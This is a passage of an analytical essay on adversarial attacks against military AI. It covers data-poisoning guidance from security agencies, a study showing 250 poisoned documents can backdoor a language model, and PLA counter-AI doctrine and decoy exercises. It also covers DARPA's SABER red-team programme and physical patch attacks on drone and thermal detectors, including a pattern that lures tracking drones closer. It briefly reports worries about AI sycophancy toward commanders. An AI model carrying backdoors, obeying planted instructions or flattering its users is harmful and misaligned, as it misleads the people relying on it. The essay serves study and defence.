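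A squadron that uses software to spot vehicles could start with the attacker's goal it fears most, which is probably to avoid detection. It could then identify the classes of attack that serve that goal and check its precautions against each one. This is ordinary threat modelling, and a criminal could have the goals that Digital Watch lists as easily as a general could. A planner would need other tools to judge whether blinding the detector would make an ally doubt a promise.

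The NCSC regards standard controls as the foundation, but warns that weaknesses specific to machine learning often need dedicated defences, which are not yet mature or widely used. Its earlier *Principles for the security of machine learning* describes many of the defences in the academic literature as possibly imperfect, or untested outside research, and therefore concentrates on practical steps.

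More detailed guidance came in May 2025 from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) names defence contractors and the owners of national security systems among the intended readers. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends ten practices. Several are ordinary precautions for sensitive records, such as encrypting data, restricting access to it and wiping old drives.

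The most important defenses against data poisoning are tracking where data came from and checking whether anyone has changed it. Operators should prefer authoritative sources and log every change in a database that allows additions but no silent edits. Anyone who revises a dataset should digitally sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the operator should stop the run and audit the whole database.

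One attack in the guidance shows how well this approach can work. Large collections of captioned images are often only lists of web addresses from which developers download the pictures. Some of those addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone can buy such a domain and put different pictures there, so developers download images that the collection's compilers never saw. The agencies estimate that an attacker could often poison a dataset this way for about $1,000, and in one case for $60.

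The remedy takes almost no effort. When compilers add a picture to the dataset, they also record its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. The developer recalculates the string after downloading and discards any picture that doesn't match. This routine check stops the attack, provided that the compilers recorded the hashes and the developers use them.

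A hash can prove that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the file's contents were reliable to begin with. Genuine drone footage of a Russian unit deliberately acting to mislead would pass all the checks, because the deception took place in front of the camera.

The agencies are also less confident about material from the open web. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a page is copied, leaving editors no time to remove them. The agencies cite an estimate that this method could corrupt up to 6.5 per cent of the encyclopedia. They suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them, but admit that reviewers may miss subtle changes. Pages that developers gather from the wider web have no trusted editor and no original to compare with. Developers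 could accept an image's caption only if it appears on many separate sites. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data properly not to use it for now.

The agencies' test for recognising an attack is the weakest part of their advice. Any deployed model gradually becomes less accurate as the world comes to differ from its training data, which engineers call data drift. The agencies advise operators to treat gradual change as probable drift and abrupt change as probable tampering. This is sensible for a company that runs a spam filter, but it could mislead in war. If an enemy poisoned a model a little each month, the damage would look like drift. A model's accuracy may also collapse on the first morning of an offensive because the enemy has brought vehicles that nobody had photographed before. Operators following the rule would then suspect an attack at the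 moment when a false accusation would do most harm. The rule would also miss a dormant backdoor.

Other guidance treats attacks on models as part of routine procurement. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) tells organisations that ordinary rules for managing suppliers still apply to AI, alongside some new ones. In March 2026 the NSA listed poisoning, hidden backdoors and evasion among the risks of the AI supply chain, together with faults in software and infrastructure, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. Europe has gone further than guidance and written a standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes its minimum measures against data poisoning, model manipulation and indirect prompt injection. A method for checking whether products meet them is in preparation. A defence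 ministry could write such a standard into its contracts.

### American threat warnings and fast adoption

American intelligence agencies also describe AI as a strategic matter, though mostly for a different reason. According to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, they call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" in their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment and warn that adversaries use it to gain military power, cyber capabilities and global influence. That warning is about hostile use of AI, so it does little to help an officer find out whether someone has tampered with a targeting system.

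The Pentagon is adopting AI quickly. In an article promoting a defence research conference, the trade site ExecutiveGov describes the department's move to commercial language models as part of its transformation into an "AI-first fighting force". On security, the article cites America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025. The plan requires AI in national security to be secure by design, meaning that developers build in protection from the start. It also encourages government agencies to share information about threats.

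Adopting AI quickly conflicts with keeping it secure. Commercial language models learn partly from the open web, the kind of data the security agencies trust least, and a Pentagon official using a chatbot cannot inspect what it learned from. The agencies advise buyers to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised, but a developer could truthfully certify this for a model with an undiscovered backdoor. The agencies also describe filtering data at this scale as a "best-effort endeavor". That may be good enough for drafting letters, but it is less reassuring for intelligence work, where a few planted documents could matter.

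Some of the agencies' advice may not work against that threat. They suggest adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided that these are few. But the 250 poisoned documents that Hershkovitz cites would be enough for a model of any size, according to ExecutiveGov's report on a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the total, a developer who doubles the clean data gains very little. However, the trigger word in that experiment only made the model produce gibberish, and making a model give a plausible but false military assessment may well be harder.

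### The argument that the threat is overstated

Some sceptics go further and doubt that attacks on models will matter much on a battlefield. Hinton (2023) raises this question in *Adversarial AI*, an analysis for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Hinton was a serving artillery officer with experience of air defence and drones, and writes mainly about coloured patches that are supposed to hide aircraft or vehicles from recognition software.

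Much of the research on these patches used still photographs with the pattern pasted on digitally. Nobody had attached the patches to a real aircraft and flown a camera over it. A patch has to work from changing angles, and its designer doesn't know how large the target will appear in the picture. A pattern that is too small won't work, while one that is too large may attract attention. Designing a separate pattern for every model an enemy might use is also expensive.

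Hinton cites one experiment in which researchers wove patches into camouflage paint, and the software still identified a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video, which was enough to track it. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels about 37 metres between one detection and the next. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, the software detected the vehicle in about one frame in a hundred, so patches that fooled it 99 per cent of the time still failed to hide the vehicle. The researchers concluded that truly deceptive patches would have to be as big as football fields, which would restrict the method to valuable targets that don't move.

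A detection in a single frame is much more useful if the detector rarely raises false alarms. If the detector also mistakes a barn for a tank in one frame out of a hundred, an analyst can't tell which brief detections deserve attention, so the camouflage still works.

Hinton warns that, in the worst cases, someone could trick an AI system into targeting the wrong people, and that developers who concentrate on making their systems work while neglecting security are making a mistake. Hinton also reports research finding that a specialised attack can overcome any defence, but considers attacks on AI brittle and expects good design to blunt most of them. These views are compatible because an enemy who knows exactly which model it faces may succeed where one who is guessing fails. Hinton therefore recommends denying information to attackers and making their work uneconomical.

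The argument is strongest for painted patterns and moving vehicles, and it applies poorly to language models. A hidden instruction on a web page works the same way from every angle and doesn't need to be large. The objections about angles and distance don't apply to poisoning either. Hinton wrote before the Pentagon gave language models to millions of staff.

Others have suspected exaggeration because of earlier scares. *AI and Cyber*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compares anxiety about AI in cyber security to the fear of "cyber war", in which people kept expecting one enormous attack whatever the evidence showed. The piece is about AI and hacking in general. The comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence, but one failed prediction can't show that the next is wrong.

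### A familiar weakness with strategic consequences

AI's weaknesses are new to an engineer who has to repair a model, but a minister deciding who should be responsible for them may find them quite familiar. In joint guidelines published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2023), government agencies state that AI systems face "new types of vulnerabilities" in addition to existing cyber threats. Hinton gives a practical reason to agree. A company can patch a flaw in ordinary software, but the owner of a poisoned model has to go back to an untainted version and retrain it, which may be very expensive. Kunertova could reply that the attackers still want the same things, and that good security habits still stop many of them.

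The strategic importance of an attack depends on what the victim was using the system for, not on whether the attack is new. Intercepting messages was already an old practice in 1917, when British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram's publication helped to bring the United States into the First World War. A prompt injection that makes a supply clerk's chatbot misfile a form is new in almost every respect but has no strategic effect.

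Few of the people who treat attacks on AI as a security problem deny that they can also be a strategic threat. Kunertova accepts that interference could impair NATO's ability to see, decide and act, and wants the allies to agree in advance how they would respond. The security agencies are writing for operators, so their silence about deterrence is little evidence of whether they believe in it. RAND's researchers want governments both to make AI more robust and to treat attacks on it as a risk to stability.

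The first disagreement is about whether ordinary security is good enough. Most security practice aims to keep losses tolerable over time. A bank can live with one fraudulent payment in 10,000 because the honest payments cover the cost. An air-defence commander can't rely on averages in the same way, since an enemy may save its best attack for a single night. Supporters of the engineering view can answer that armies have always faced surprise and deal with it by keeping reserves and alternatives, which is what Kunertova means by redundancy. That answer works only if the alternative is ready, since a fallback that nobody has practised since the software arrived would fail too.

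In the engineering view, people are both the check on a model's errors and the weakest part of the system. Checking need not take an impossible amount of work. Maven helped to choose about 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign. Spending 20 minutes checking each one would have taken about 670 hours, which about 21 people could have done in three shifts of seven. But a checker who sees only the data that misled the model may well agree with it. Useful checking needs a separate source of information, which may be scarce in the first days of a war.

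The other disagreement is about what to tell an adversary. Kunertova recommends that NATO show that it can recover from attacks while hiding how its sensitive AI works, so that an enemy can't estimate what an attack would achieve. RAND's researchers want channels through which governments can ask each other about a suspected attack. The two policies are partly compatible, but a government that asks whether a rival has interfered with its air-defence software reveals that something is wrong with it, and in a crisis it might prefer to say nothing.

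## The view that an enemy's AI is a target to exploit

RAND's researchers and Kunertova write for governments that have military AI and want to keep it working. An army that expects to fight such a government has reason to see the weaknesses in that AI as an opportunity. If its counter-AI can make the enemy's models fail at the right moment, it doesn't need better models than the enemy has.

The fullest public statement of this view is Chinese, and it grew out of an older idea about war between systems. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US congressional commission that Chinese scholars describe modern war as a confrontation between systems. American forces draw their power from the network that connects them, but the network also makes them depend on one another, so an enemy who breaks the right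 connection doesn't have to sink every ship to defeat them. Counter-AI applies the same reasoning to the models that process the network's data.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides counter-AI into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Its official newspaper, PLA Daily, set out this scheme in May 2025. The main English account is *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, by Tye Graham and Peter W. Singer, published in Defense One that November.

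Attacks on data mislead the enemy's software, either through data poisoning or by changing how a vehicle appears to sensors. Coatings and emitters can copy another vehicle's radar, heat and visual profile, and even its engine vibration. Copying so many signals at once is presumably meant to defeat sensor fusion. Software that compares camera and radar data may flag an object that looks like a lorry on one and a tank on the other, but an object that looks like a lorry on both shows no mismatch.

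Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs to exploit the way a model reaches its decisions. Some models learn by trial and error, guided by a reward score, and PLA writers propose confusing the signals behind that score so that the model searches fruitlessly. Others suggest testing how enemy algorithms make decisions, then manoeuvring in ways that don't fit the patterns those algorithms rely on. Such attacks require far more knowledge of the enemy's software than a decoy does.

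PLA writers describe two ways to attack an enemy's computing power. "Hard kill" means physical or cyber strikes on data centres and communication links. "Soft kill" means flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers are too busy to do useful work.

The PLA Daily series recommends attacking all three together, and a made-up example shows why that could work. Suppose a targeting cell's computer can examine 500 objects a minute with its best model, and 300 real objects appear each minute. If the enemy adds 700 false ones, the computer can examine only half of the 1,000. It can't tell in advance which are real, so it misses about 150 real objects a minute. The operators could switch to a simpler model that is fast enough for all 1,000, but that model may be easier to fool with disguised vehicles, in which case the attack on computing power would have made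 the attack on data more effective.

Much of this scheme, including the physical strikes and the electromagnetic noise, is not adversarial machine learning. Like Kunertova, the PLA defines attacks on AI broadly, which makes sense for a planner who only cares whether the enemy's system stops working. But this breadth makes the scheme weak evidence that China is skilled at attacking models. The categories also seem unsettled. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists poisoned data and backdoors as forms of soft kill, although they corrupt a model instead of tying up its computers.

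### The Zhurihe exercise

Zhurihe is a large training ground in the Gobi Desert. In one night exercise there, Blue Force, which plays the enemy, fired on Red Force's artillery in waves and appeared to destroy it. Blue then began moving its guns to avoid return fire, but the controllers stopped the action and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

The Red commander explained afterwards that Red had filled the area with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had selected these fakes as targets, and Blue's guns had revealed their positions by firing at them.

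Such a trap can strongly favor the side that sets it. If Red has 12 real guns and 36 convincing decoys, and Blue fires at 24 positions, Blue will hit about six real guns on average. Each of the 24 fire missions reveals a Blue gun, even if it hits a decoy.

Blue would have done just as badly without AI if human observers had chosen the targets and been unable to tell the guns apart. Defense One's account doesn't separate the errors of Blue's software from those of its officers, so the exercise can't show that AI made Blue easier to fool. AI may have led Blue to make the mistake faster. A staff that needed an hour to plan the strike might have noticed that the enemy's guns were suspiciously easy to find.

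The PLA evidently expects enemies to use the same tricks against it, and other drills train its troops to recognize deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its exercises, so that pilots had to work out which were decoys. Chinese researchers have also designed a framework that would let an underwater drone ignore acoustic decoys when it attacks a ship.

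### Teaching officers to overrule their own AI

The PLA also worries that its officers will trust AI too much. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on AI and amplify biases in the training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations and war games so that officers practise spotting and rejecting bad advice. Later commentary proposed that instructors record when an officer overrides a faulty algorithm and have the officer explain why.

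A newer worry is that AI will tell commanders what they want to hear. Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that a June 2026 PLA Daily article called this a "severe threat". Models that learn from human feedback may endorse a user's errors and leave out alternatives. Practice in overruling AI won't help much, because officers rarely think to overrule advice that agrees with them.

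The PLA publicly insists that humans must keep the final decision. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) used keywords to count PLA Daily articles that explicitly gave a human commander the last word over AI. These rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while coverage of AI grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Because the newspaper prints nothing without official approval, the counts reflect the PLA's official position. They don't measure whether officers would reject a machine's advice in practice.

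PLA officers may struggle to overrule software, because doing so takes experience and confidence. The PLA has long complained that many of its officers have trouble judging a situation or making decisions on their own. Lim adds that the top command is losing its experienced members. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience.

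### Doctrine, training and proven capability

The Chinese concept is best documented as doctrine. The PLA has published it, and state media often return to the theme. Chinascope's English summary of a People's Daily article from 1 January 2026 describes electronic warfare in which decoys draw the opponent's fire while real forces move through the gaps.

The PLA's doctrine on attacking enemy AI also reflects fears about its own. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. Chinese authors worried that adversaries would exploit backdoors in the PLA's AI, deceive it with fake signals, maps and videos, or attack its computing centres and power plants. These attacks look very much like the ones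 the PLA plans to use against others. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) had already found concern about bad data and manipulation in PLA Daily articles from 2023.

The evidence about training is thinner. Accounts of a handful of exercises, mostly from official Chinese media, show that some units practise with decoys, but not how many units do so or how often the decoys fail. Armies also tend to publicise exercises that teach a neat lesson.

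Purchase requests are closer evidence of the PLA's capability than doctrine is, but they show only what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET of thousands of PLA purchase requests from 2023 and 2024, found an emphasis on countering American advantages, above all by detecting ships and submarines and by counteracting space-based systems. Chinese companies also sell products that suit the doctrine. Defense One lists camouflage that hides radar and infrared signatures, inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and generators of false radar targets. It also lists software from firms such as Tencent and RealAI that tests models by trying to fool them. The companies sell this software for defence, but an attacker could also use it to find inputs that a model misreads.

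None of this shows the PLA defeating a foreign army's AI, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate groups of unmanned systems, and no evidence of concrete applications. They also caution that academic journals may not reflect what units do. Inflatable radar vehicles are a real capability, but public evidence suggests that the PLA does not yet have a reliable way to disrupt an American algorithm in wartime.

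### Australian, Taiwanese and American proposals

Weaker powers have an interest in counter-AI because it could turn an opponent's investment into a liability. Another essay in The Forge, the Australian defence website, argues that Australia can't win an AI race against China or the United States, since its main fund for new defence technology commits only about half a billion dollars over a decade. The essay recommends that Australia specialise in breaking its adversaries' AI instead.

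The essay divides thinking about counter-AI into three schools: Britain and the United States favour defensive resilience, China and Russia favour striking an enemy's AI before it is in use, and Israel and Singapore combine the two. It recommends the combined approach for Australia. The division is too simple, because the PLA also puts a good deal of effort into resisting deception, and American writers have openly proposed attacks on enemy AI.

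Because a full counter-AI force would take years to build, the essay suggests two stopgaps. A "data desert" is an area where jamming, false signals and silence leave enemy AI with almost nothing reliable to process. "Inverse logic" means acting in ways no model would predict, such as faking fleet movements or making drones fly like flocks of birds, so that the enemy's software does useless work or returns the decision to humans.

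An AI system trained on abundant data is not necessarily helpless without it. Wang and colleagues describe Chinese researchers working on this problem with models that learn from small samples and methods that correct for interference in underwater and aerial data. Depriving Chinese AI of data would presumably degrade it, but its designers already expect shortages.

The essay discusses the risks more openly than most. Hiding information on a large scale could reduce allies' trust in Australia, and an opponent might mistake a defensive blackout for preparations to attack. Erratic behaviour might also push an enemy's AI towards aggressive choices. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the PLA literature paid little attention to escalation.

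*A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese naval journal, raises the concern that Chinese decision systems, which can infer what they cannot see, might locate forces that Taiwan has hidden. It recommends that Taiwan's navy use polluted data and tactical deception to undermine these systems.

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), published in a Pentagon journal, argues that armed forces should aim for "analytic superiority", the ability to collect data, build models and use them while denying an adversary the same. Its offensive options include breaking into an opponent's computing infrastructure, poisoning its data and weakening its models. It also describes an enemy who hides exploits in the other side's infrastructure and activates them when war begins. Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency, which also issues guidance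 telling operators how to keep poisoned data out. The agency has long both protected American systems and penetrated foreign ones.

FPRI (2025), an American think tank, published an argument that if Chinese commanders come to rely on algorithm-generated tactics, the United States and its allies could defeat them with moves the software didn't predict.

Chuck de Caro, a former researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, called in C4ISRNET for a full doctrine of AI countermeasures. De Caro's analogy is chaff, the strips of aluminium foil that Allied bombers dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The modern equivalent would be to flood the internet with misleading material for Chinese language models to absorb. De Caro also suggests giving new weapons names so ambiguous that searches for them return rubbish.

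This proposal could easily backfire, because American models, including those the Pentagon uses, would absorb the same material. Unlike chaff, which drifts to the ground within hours, a false web page can remain in circulation for years and mislead whoever collects it.

### Using a weakness or reporting it

Suppose an engineer working for the British army discovers that a popular open-source vehicle detector stops working when a certain pattern appears on camouflage netting. If the army tells the developers, they may be able to fix the flaw, which would make everyone who uses the detector safer, including any Russian unit that has built it into a drone. The army could instead keep the flaw secret and print the pattern on its own netting to hide vehicles from those drones.

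Governments have faced this dilemma with ordinary software for years. In 2017 hackers published a method of breaking into Windows computers that the National Security Agency is widely believed to have developed and kept secret. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. The attackers behind WannaCry soon used the method, and their attack disrupted British hospitals.

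AI gives armies more reason to keep flaws secret. When a software company fixes a flaw in a public product, attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. An army can retrain a classified detector without revealing anything, so it can protect itself and leave the weakness in everyone else's models. This leaves allies and civilians exposed, because a trick that works against a Russian detector may well work against a Polish one.

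This conflicts with RAND's advice that governments share incidents and techniques with allies. A government saving its best technique for a war would have to withhold it. It may also hesitate to accept limits on interfering with AI, or to let foreign inspectors see what it has prepared, which makes any negotiation harder.

The case for secrecy also has weaknesses. A hidden technique can stop working, as a dormant backdoor can, and nobody can be sure that the enemy hasn't found the same flaw. One aim of The Forge's essay is to make adversaries doubt their own AI, which is hard to do without revealing something. An enemy who loses confidence in its AI may go back to human judgement, leaving no AI for the technique to fool.

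Chaff shows how long such a dilemma can last. British scientists had it ready in 1942, but commanders held it back for more than a year, partly because they feared that Germany would copy the idea and blind British radar. Germany had also developed chaff and withheld it for the same reason. Britain first used chaff over Hamburg in July 1943, once its leaders judged they had more to gain than to lose.

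### Deception as an old and lawful part of war

People who favour exploiting an enemy's AI can reply that this is not sinister, because armies have always tried to deceive whoever or whatever is watching them. A camera connected to a neural network is only the latest observer. On this view, a government that plans to fool enemy detectors is no more reckless than one that camouflages its lorries.

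The law supports much of this. The 1907 Hague Regulations permit ruses of war, and the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The protocol forbids perfidy, which includes killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to have legal protection, for instance as a civilian. Red Force's decoy guns at Zhurihe would be lawful in a real war.

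A pattern that makes a detector label a tank as a bus, like the decoys mentioned in The Forge's essay, is harder to judge. The crew isn't dressed as civilians and a person would still see a tank, but the software labels it a civilian vehicle. The rule's drafters had human victims of deception in mind, so it is unclear how the rule applies when the deception affects only software. Either way, an enemy who learns that tanks can register as buses may start firing at buses.

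The comparison with camouflage is weakest for measures that reach beyond the battlefield. A strike on a commercial data centre that serves an army could also cut off hospitals and banks, and the attacker would have to weigh that harm. De Caro suggests that the developers of a sufficiently dangerous AI become strategic targets themselves, citing the 1943 bombing of German rocket scientists at Peenemünde.

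The rules on ruses apply to armed conflict, but an attacker would have to poison a public dataset or plant a backdoor years earlier, in peacetime. The corrupted data might also reach a hospital's software before it reached an army's.

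## Whether the attacks work outside the laboratory

Plans to exploit an enemy's AI and fears for one's own both depend on attacks that work against real equipment. In March 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a programme to find out whether they do. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to AI on the battlefield was largely unknown.

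DARPA had an interest in describing a gap that its own programme would fill. But a proven attack on a military system would have been an even stronger argument for funding the programme, so the agency had little reason to omit one unless it was classified.

The public evidence varies in how close it comes to war. Digital tests change image files on a computer, and physical tests put an object in front of a real camera. Some researchers and propagandists have gone further and tried to corrupt systems that people use every day. A little evidence comes from combat.

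### DARPA's test programme

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) is the call for proposals for a programme that pays for a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that American forces could field within one to three years. It notes that most earlier researchers gave themselves a copy of the model and complete control over the data it received. An enemy has to steal the model or attack without it, and has to deceive its sensors in changing light and from changing angles. DARPA therefore regards laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks work, and calls it "an open question" whether attacks in the field would reach it.

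SABER consists of two exercises, each lasting nine months. In the first, a vehicle drives itself across country to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, drones fly reconnaissance or strike missions and the red team tries to make them fail. According to the call for proposals, the red team is not guaranteed passwords, ready-made backdoors or model weights. It may alter the surroundings, interfere with sensors or hack into the data used for retraining, but the AI itself has to fail, so hacking the steering directly doesn't count.

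DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the organisers will vary how much the attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none. This may be the most useful part of the design, because most of the disagreement about field attacks is about how much an enemy could find out, and SABER could measure how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker.

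The scoring is less helpful. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, gives the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and money the attack takes, converted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to one. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 12 under attack, so P is 0.6. Suppose also that damage has half the weight, time and cost have a quarter each, and T and C are both 0.4. The weighted sum is then 0.5 and R is 2.

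DARPA wants R to rise 20 per cent above its starting value by the third experiment and hopes for 40 per cent by the fourth. In the example, the team could reach 40 per cent without slowing the vehicle any more, by making the attack about 70 per cent quicker and cheaper. That would matter to an army, but a higher R does not necessarily mean that an attack has become more dangerous.

At least three companies have contracts. Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million and BAE Systems $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The competition drew 51 bids, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks government contracts.

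According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian told an interviewer that four months of planning would come before the first exercise. Counting from the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise until late 2027. If DARPA has kept to that plan, the red team had finished three of its first four experiments by December 2026. No results appear to be public.

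SABER is also limited to AI that interprets data, such as software that recognises vehicles. It leaves out language models, so even a complete set of results would not show whether attacks work on the chatbots that Pentagon staff now use.

### Printed patterns seen from above

Until DARPA publishes results, the best evidence about evasion comes from researchers who printed patterns and filmed them. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. They designed both with full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, an older but widely used model.

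On a computer, the strips worked better than the roof pattern, cutting the detector's confidence that a car was there by 86 per cent on average, against 73 per cent. Outdoors, the roof patterns worked better. Seen from about 40 metres, patterns the size of a large poster cut the detector's confidence by 66 to 80 per cent, while the strips cut it by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another. A roof pattern moves with the car, but Woo and Lee think the strips depend on precise alignment with it, which small errors in placement can spoil.

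These numbers show that printed patterns can work at tens of metres on a real street, but not how often a car disappears. Suppose the detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. A pattern that leaves a quarter of that confidence lowers it to about 0.23 and hides the car, but if three quarters is left, the confidence is about 0.68 and the detector still reports the car. In three car park tests from 60 metres, roof patterns left 21, 51 and 75 per cent of the confidence, so the same method could hide one car and fail to hide the next. Woo and Lee credit the field measurements to a 2022 experiment by other researchers, so the measurements are also older than the paper.

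Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, took more account of the physical limits of printed patterns. They measured which colours their printer could reproduce, confined the pattern to a flat panel on the vehicle, and blurred out detail that a camera at altitude would miss. They tested the decals in a simulator.

Their best-studied target was a model that marks which pixels in a picture belong to a vehicle, and the attackers had a copy of it. When the camera looked almost straight down from 19 to 30 metres, the decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 per cent at 40 to 50 metres and 4 per cent above 50 metres. The viewing angle mattered as much. Averaged over all heights, the decal succeeded 29 per cent of the time within 10 degrees of vertical and never beyond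 60 degrees.

Distance weakens the attack by lowering the resolution at which the drone sees the decal. At the resolution for which Shrestha and colleagues designed the decal, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide spanned about 36 pixels. At twice the height it would span 18, and much of the pattern would blur into flat colour. A military drone with a strong zoom lens could get the same resolution from much higher up, so the heights in the study do not carry over directly. A longer lens doesn't change the viewing angle, however, and many drones see a vehicle from the side for most of their approach.

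The decals barely affected ordinary object detectors. Shrestha and colleagues also tested plain decals of the same size, to separate the effect of the calculated pattern from that of putting any object on the vehicle. Plain decals alone produced between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors, and the calculated pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Published success rates that lack such a comparison probably exaggerate how much the calculated pattern contributes.

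Another of their experiments helps to explain why digital tests look so alarming. They calculated a separate printable pattern for each of 24 overhead pictures of vehicles, and all 24 attacks succeeded. A single pattern that had to work on every vehicle, at every height and in every position succeeded on 42 per cent of the same pictures. An army that paints its lorries has to use a single pattern of this kind, because it can't repaint them for each frame of an enemy's video.

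Finally, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decals, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed the models from distances scaled to match the simulation. None of the 21 attacks worked. If each attack had a 13.3 per cent chance of success, 21 failures in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time. The test therefore rules out success rates above about 13 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it does not rule out the 12 per cent predicted in simulation. The researchers say the test is no evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

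### Heat cameras, tracking drones and several sensors

A printed pattern can't adapt to a new background as its wearer moves. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable patch of 24 tiles for use against thermal cameras, built at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. An electrical signal changes how much heat each tile radiates without changing its temperature, so the wearer can switch patterns when moving from open country into a town.

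In digital tests the patch defeated the detector 96 per cent of the time. In physical tests from several angles and distances, a fixed pattern succeeded 77 per cent of the time on average, and switching patterns raised the rate to as much as 92 per cent in complicated surroundings. These rates are high for real hardware, although an average over several distances can hide a steep drop at the longest distance. The patch also has to hide only a person, who is much smaller than a tank and has no hot engine. Even so, it is a better sign of Chinese progress in attacking algorithms than the decoy guns at Zhurihe, because it is designed to exploit the way a detector processes an image.

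The most complete physical attack so far affected a drone's movements as well as its vision. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone draws a box around its target and moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, as it does when the person walks away, the drone flies closer. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the box shrink while the person stood still.

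An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the pattern makes the box half as tall as it should be, a drone set to stay 16 metres away will stop at 8. To bring the drone closer still, the pattern has to shrink the box further as the drone approaches, and Xie and colleagues designed theirs to do that. They could then catch the drone with a net gun or let it crash into the umbrella.

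Xie and colleagues' attack, which pulls a tracking drone closer, worked every time on a drone they had built themselves and whose tracking model they knew completely. It also worked on three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without access to their software. These tests answered two common objections to laboratory research, that the attackers know too much and that a wrong label may not affect the whole machine. However, the researchers mostly considered drones tracking a person from within 20 metres, and the commercial drones they attacked were consumer products. A soldier would also be unlikely to want to pull a drone closer if it carried explosives.

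All these attacks targeted one kind of camera. Success against a colour camera may be little evidence that a pattern will work on a system that also uses a thermal camera, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey of the field. Researchers have made patches that fool both, so adding a thermal camera does not fully protect a system, but such a patch has to look right in ordinary light and also give off the right pattern of heat. The ground vehicle in SABER will probably carry colour and thermal cameras, radar, laser ranging and satellite navigation. DARPA has told bidders that they must consider effects on several sensors, but there is little public research to help them deal with all five at once.

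In the physical studies, an attacker who knows the model, stays close and faces one type of camera can succeed most of the time. Success usually drops, sometimes to zero, as the attacker loses those advantages. Soldiers in the field would normally lack at least one of them, though they could learn about the model from captured drones.

### Poisoned documents and language models

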